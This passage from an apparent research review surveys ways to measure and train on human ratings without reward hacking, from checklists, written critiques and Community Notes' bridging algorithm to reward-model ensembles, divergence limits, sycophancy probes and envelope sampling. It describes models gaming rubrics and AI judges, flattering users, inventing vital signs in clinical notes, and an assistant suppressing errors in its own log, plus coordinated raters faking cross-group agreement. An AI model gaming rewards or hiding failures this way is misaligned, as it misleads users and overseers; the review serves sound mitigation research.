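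*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains reward models on assisted ratings. Ratings from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading AI models. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, so the larger gains did not come from hiring better people. However, annotators who consult an AI model may adopt its preferences, and a reward model trained on their ratings would not necessarily score lower on a test as a result.

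McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques, but they considered it too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases in the ratings could make training less effective.

For an assistant that takes actions, such as the furniture shop's, the most useful evidence would be a log showing whether the booking command succeeded. The log should come from the delivery system, because an assistant that controls its own log can suppress the error messages, as in the installation example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

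### Checklists

An answer with errors can still earn a high overall rating if it is charming, so some developers replace the single rating with a checklist of criteria (a rubric). Models can game rubrics too. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction that an AI judge scored against a fixed rubric. The score rose close to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve.

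In their alternative, the model writes several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The average reward within a group is always one half, so rewards cannot all rise to a ceiling, and a story scores higher only by beating the model's other stories for the same prompt. The researchers also add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight. With four criteria in use, the newest counts for 50% and the other three for about 17% each.

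On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the new method won 73.9% of contests against the original model, compared with 57.5% for the fixed checklist. It was still improving after 1,000 steps, while the fixed checklist had levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Its scores on a test of health conversations were also 14.6% higher than the original model's.

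This is one of the few changes in measurement that researchers have tested under long optimisation, but an AI model did the rating throughout training. The human readers also gave an overall preference, which is a reasonable measure for a story but a much weaker one for medical advice. Once the last criterion is added, the list is fixed again, and further optimisation can reduce any quality it leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. If human annotators use the checklist, an assertive tone can distort even their separate judgements of factual errors.

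### Written reasons

Developers can also ask raters to explain their choices, since a written reason is harder to get right by luck than a choice between two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. Developers usually train these models only on whether the choice matches a human label. When leading models chose correctly, 20 to 30% of their critiques were still flawed. For example, a critique might praise one answer's structure but miss the historical errors in the other.

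Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as a human's. Reward models trained this way predicted people's choices better than models trained on choices alone. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained another model to predict the bonus where there was no human critique, and updated it throughout training.

How Wang and colleagues measured similarity mattered a great deal. Recall, the share of the human's points that the critique covers, was the most accurate measure in a small test, but training on it tended to lead to reward hacking. For example, if the human made two points and the model lists twenty, including both of the human's, recall is 100% even though 90% of the list is irrelevant. They instead used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the model's points that match. The list of twenty would score only 0.18,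 well short of the 0.5 needed for the bonus. CriticGPT shows a similar trade-off, since longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more.

The reasons people give for their choices are not fully reliable either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped the responses that people had chosen, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If people do not recognise their own choices, explanations they write afterwards may reveal little about why they made them. In a separate test with half the preference labels corrupted, Wu found that best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising as N grew.

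### Agreement across opposed groups

When raters disagree along a known divide, a developer can reward responses that both sides like. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, ranks contributions this way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which predicts each rating as

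rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful. The algorithm estimates every term from past ratings, without information on anyone's politics. It assigns similar viewpoints to raters who tend to approve of the same notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which X publishes a note if its helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

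Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1. Let μ be 0.2 and every rater's leniency be 0, and let a "helpful" rating count as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Everyone in the larger group rates note P helpful, and everyone in the smaller group rates it not helpful. In each group, 70% rate note Q helpful.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 90% | 70% |
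| Average rating, larger group | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating, smaller group | 0 | 0.7 |
| Estimated helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Estimated viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

The figures for note P come from solving two equations, 0.2 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 1 and 0.2 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 0. An earlier version of the system published notes with at least 84% approval, so it would have published P and rejected Q.

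Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter found in survey experiments that notes chosen by the new method improved readers' understanding. On the live site, people who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts. Raters on one side can no longer get a note chosen just by outnumbering the other side, but a note that appeals to both sides can still be wrong.

The larger group can get note P published if some of its members pose as members of the smaller group. Suppose ten of them have rated past notes as the smaller group would, so the algorithm gives them a viewpoint of +1, and they now approve of P. The smaller group's average rises to 0.5, P's estimated helpfulness rises to 0.55 and its viewpoint to −0.25, and X publishes it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which coordinated groups fake agreement across viewpoints by exploiting the core calculation, without needing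 a software fault. X's deployed system has additional defences.

Blocking good notes may be easier still. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as on the real site, it withheld more than 40% under every condition they tried. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, even without coordinating, it published no helpful notes. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but above that share, the bad raters shifted the consensus.

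In a chatbot, this method would help against answers that flatter one political camp, but not against compliments or false booking confirmations, which please people on every side. Most chatbot replies get at most one rating, so the developer would have to show the same reply to people from both groups or predict how each group would rate it, and a policy could learn to exploit those predictions.

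### Paying for informative ratings

Strategyproof aggregation deals with raters who lie to influence the policy. Paid annotators more often have too little reason to take care, since they may earn as much for a careless rating as for a careful one. Peer prediction pays them according to how their ratings relate to other people's, so the developer does not need to know the right answers.

In one simple version, a rater earns a point for matching a second rater's verdict on the same response and loses a point for matching that rater's verdict on an unrelated response. Suppose half of all responses are good and careful raters judge each one correctly 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree on the same response 68% of the time and on unrelated responses 50% of the time, so each earns 0.18 points on average. Two raters who approve of everything always match, so their gains and losses cancel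 out. Raters who guess at random also earn nothing on average.

However, the payment rewards any shared signal, even one unrelated to quality. If both raters approve of the longer half of responses, they always agree on the same response and earn 0.5 points, nearly three times as much as for careful work. A rater would also lose money by noticing an error that most others miss. Peer prediction could therefore reduce random ratings while strengthening the biases that raters share, which are the ones that training amplifies. It is also of little use for ordinary thumbs-up ratings, because nobody pays users to give them.

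### The designs compared

| Design | Gap addressed | Best evidence | Remaining way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Short horizon | Liang and colleagues cut regret from 64% to 23% after training on simulated ratings | Cause harm that users do not discover, or talk them out of good choices |
| Independent raters | Biased taste | Indirect and mixed | Appeal to mistakes and tastes that strangers share |
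| AI critiques | Errors that raters miss | McAleese and colleagues found faults in answers rated flawless, but trained no policy on the new ratings | Make errors that the critic also misses |
| Quotations and search results | Errors that raters miss | Jain and colleagues improved new raters' accuracy, but not practised raters', and trained no policy | Make false claims that selective quotations seem to support |
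| Checklists that grow in stages | Biased taste | Motwani and colleagues achieved a 70.5% human win rate over the original model, with an AI judge in training | Neglect qualities that are not on the list |
| Written reasons | Correct choices made for bad reasons | Wang and colleagues trained more accurate reward models | List every possible point, if only coverage counts |
| Stated preference in place of engagement | Impulsive reactions | Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets that users had already rated | Supply views the user already holds |
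| Agreement across groups | Merged views | Wojcik and colleagues tested published notes on a live site | Pose as the other side, or use flattery that works on everyone |
| Peer prediction | Careless ratings | The calculation for two raters | Agree on an easy cue such as length |

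## Tests of safer ways to train on ratings

A developer who has to work with existing ratings can still change how training uses them. Most of the methods researchers have tested assume that the ratings are right on average and that the reward model has learned them imperfectly. These methods often work well against the reward model's errors, but few of them address a bias that the raters share.

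### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings make somewhat different mistakes. A policy trained on a group of these models, called an ensemble, has fewer mistakes to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

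The experiments used labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, and were repeated with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models, and about 75% higher with the noisy labels. Those percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so whether the gold score eventually declined is more informative. It never began to fall under the lowest-score and disagreement rules, but plain averaging did overoptimise on noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which also limited the gains.

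*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results for reward models trained on people's comparisons. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they gave different scores to the responses that optimisation produced. Those with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. In best-of-N selection of summaries, an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. When a language model that had not seen those comparisons was used instead to evaluate the policies trained by reinforcement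 learning, it showed more overoptimisation.

Even the varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are unlike anything in their training data.

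In an invented example, three reward models score three replies to a user's business plan. All three overvalue the flattering reply by 1.5 points because raters liked flattery. Each model also makes random errors, including a large one by model 1 on the off-topic reply.

| Reply | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
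| Flattering | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

Model 1 alone would select the off-topic reply. Taking the lowest score across the models rules out that reply but selects the flattering reply over the frank one. Penalising disagreement between the models would not help, because they agree most about the flattering reply. Adding more models trained on the same ratings would not remove the 1.5 points.

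Using unrelated models as judges does not guarantee that reward gaming will be prevented. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, using the average of its own judgements and those of models from three other developers as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

Ensembles are also expensive to train and run. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that needs only one reward model. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of the rest, so the most damaging errors put a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response, the method calculates Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would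 move the response to the other side. It then multiplies the response's influence on training by

1 − ε/Δ

where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε at 0.2, a response with a Δ of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a Δ of 0.25 keeps 20%. In tests on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the method had a higher win rate than ensembles and other rivals in most settings, according to a gold reward model. It would probably do little about flattery that raters consistently reward, because a small change to the reward model would not reverse such a strong preference.

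### Limits other than KL divergence

The usual KL limit is weak against responses that the original policy almost never gave. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a limit based on χ² divergence, which is the new policy's average of

(new probability / old probability) − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence is about 0.02, while the χ² divergence is about a million.

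The χ² limit also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the original policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations on those responses. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a χ² divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. For the same proxy gain, the true gain is no longer guaranteed to be positive once χ² exceeds about 2.8. Developers cannot calculate r from ratings alone because they also need to know the true value of a sample of responses.

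Laidlaw and colleagues tested the limit on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to represent the true reward. On the larger model, the original policy scored 16.37, and training without any limit reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL limit gave 16.81, and with the best χ² limit 16.94. The gap between the two limits is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL limit, so the evidence that χ² is better for chatbots is slight. The researchers also found that a policy could hack the larger reward model under enough pressure, so its scores are an imperfect measure of the true reward.

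The choice of what to limit mattered more for systems that take many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Limiting each action did not improve on the original policy's true score of about −73,000, but limiting the situations the policy brought about, together with its actions in them, raised it to about −48,000. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for single chat replies, but not for an assistant working through a long task.

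A newer alternative penalises large gradients during training instead of distance from the original policy (the KL penalty). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested it as a full replacement for the KL penalty on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With the strongest reward model, where hacking was less common, gradient regularisation did slightly worse than periodically resetting the reference model.

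### Caps on individual rewards

When training combines several rewards, each may stop being useful at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use the term "proxy point" for the level beyond which more reward means worse results. Their best-performing method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward up to its proxy point but no higher. During training, a reward's weight rises while the reward is below its proxy point and can become negative once the reward exceeds it.

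The researchers tested this on GPT-2 in a dialogue task with two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. The capped method did better than ordinary training with fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Results were worse when targets were 10% too high or too low. They were also worse when targets were chosen for each reward separately, because the two rewards were correlated and raising one could change the level up to which the other remained useful.

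The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality, rather than human ratings, as the true value of these replies. They needed this average to find the proxy points, first over ten training runs and later with a search during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and also found the cap by plotting scores against a gold model. A cap might have suited Meta's chatbot, whose predicted helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, but Meta would have needed an independent measure of helpfulness to choose the cap.

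### Penalties on detected agreement

A developer who already knows which behaviour raters overvalue can subtract it from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity. They trained it on about 400 examples labelled sycophantic or not. Some of these were film-review questions in which agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong, so that the probe would not treat all agreement alike. The new reward is

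original reward − λ × sycophancy score

with λ set so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. Shapira and colleagues' theoretical penalty instead depends on the optimisation pressure and applies only to false beliefs.

In the main test, a chatbot gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. As N rose to 32 in best-of-N selection, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised reward. In a smaller test, a second reward model, trained only on AI-generated preferences, reduced this dependence even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. The first reward model had also been trained on human preferences.

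The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly, but some of its training examples were also feedback on poems. Choosing the best of 32 drafts is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy on the penalised reward, which would have shown whether the policy learned forms of flattery that the probe misses. They also did not establish how much useful feedback the penalty removes.

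### Detecting hacked responses

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to detect hacking without specifying the behaviour in advance. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and is trained to keep information that predicts raters' choices and discard the rest. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from the original policy's responses in this compressed form.

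The method adjusts that distance for how much the numbers normally vary and how they are correlated. If the numbers are roughly normally distributed, a developer can set a threshold that about 1% of the original policy's responses should exceed. If that share rises as training proceeds, it is a warning to stop. The developer can also penalise the distance during training.

Miao and colleagues trained the reward models on human comparisons and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies. With Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, the full method won 45.5% of contests against a lowest-score ensemble and lost 16.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, the compressed reward model alone lost to an ordinary one with a KL limit, by 37.8% to 29.7%, but with the distance penalty added it won by 33.9% to 27.1%.

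GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by looking for common patterns, so it is less certain that the detector works on unfamiliar ones. The detector is also poorly suited to biased ratings. If raters reward flattery, flattery helps predict their choices, so the compression should keep it. Moderate flattery also may not stand out as unusual, especially if the original policy already flattered people.

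### When to stop and what to test

Early stopping means checking the policy at intervals and keeping a version from before its quality fell. Moskovitz and colleagues say that using fresh human ratings for these checks is simple but expensive. Such checks can catch a policy that exploits the reward model in ways people dislike, but they would not have caught the models that Wen and colleagues trained, because people's approval rose while accuracy barely changed. The stopping rule needs a measure of true value that doesn't rely on the same kind of rating.

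It also needs enough checked answers. Suppose the share of answers that endorse a false belief rises from 5% to 8%. With 200 checked answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the rise is clear.

Behaviour tests before release also need something to check responses against. A developer can compare factual answers with an answer key and booking claims with the delivery system's records, but there is no answer key for whether a user should leave a partner. The test must also reproduce the conditions that trigger the behaviour, which standard sycophancy tests failed to do for Williams and colleagues' models. If the developer uses the test to choose among many versions, the final check needs questions that were not used to make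 that choice.

The methods above have had little testing against people's considered judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues and Miao and colleagues trained on human comparisons but relied on model judges for their main results. Coste and colleagues, Ono and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues used reward models as the ground truth.

### Choosing which answers to check

Checking the true value of answers is expensive, so it matters which ones a developer checks. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show that checking typical answers can miss the errors that training will exploit. Their method, envelope sampling, draws answers from the policy that would result from optimising the uncorrected reward, and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. The developer checks these answers and uses the results to correct the reward before the real training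 begins.

One test used Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model than those in most of the earlier experiments. A user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model could give either that answer or the correct one. Before optimisation, it gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising at β = 4 for a judge instructed to reward agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 checks on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the checked answers were correct and did not help identify the judge's mistake. With 256 checks chosen by envelope sampling, it fell to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the effect of optimisation directly, without training a model.

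Researchers trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, which rewarded notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight checked notes, and GPT-5.6 Terra assessed quality in place of physicians.

| Measure | Before training | Trained after checks on typical notes | Trained after envelope sampling |
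|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality score, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was hardly better than the untrained model's. The theory also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually cannot verify.

A simpler option is to train a trial version on the uncorrected reward and check its answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this is not enough when the judge overvalues several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. The trial version mostly produces the most overvalued kind, so the checks may miss the others until the model learns to produce them in a later round of training.
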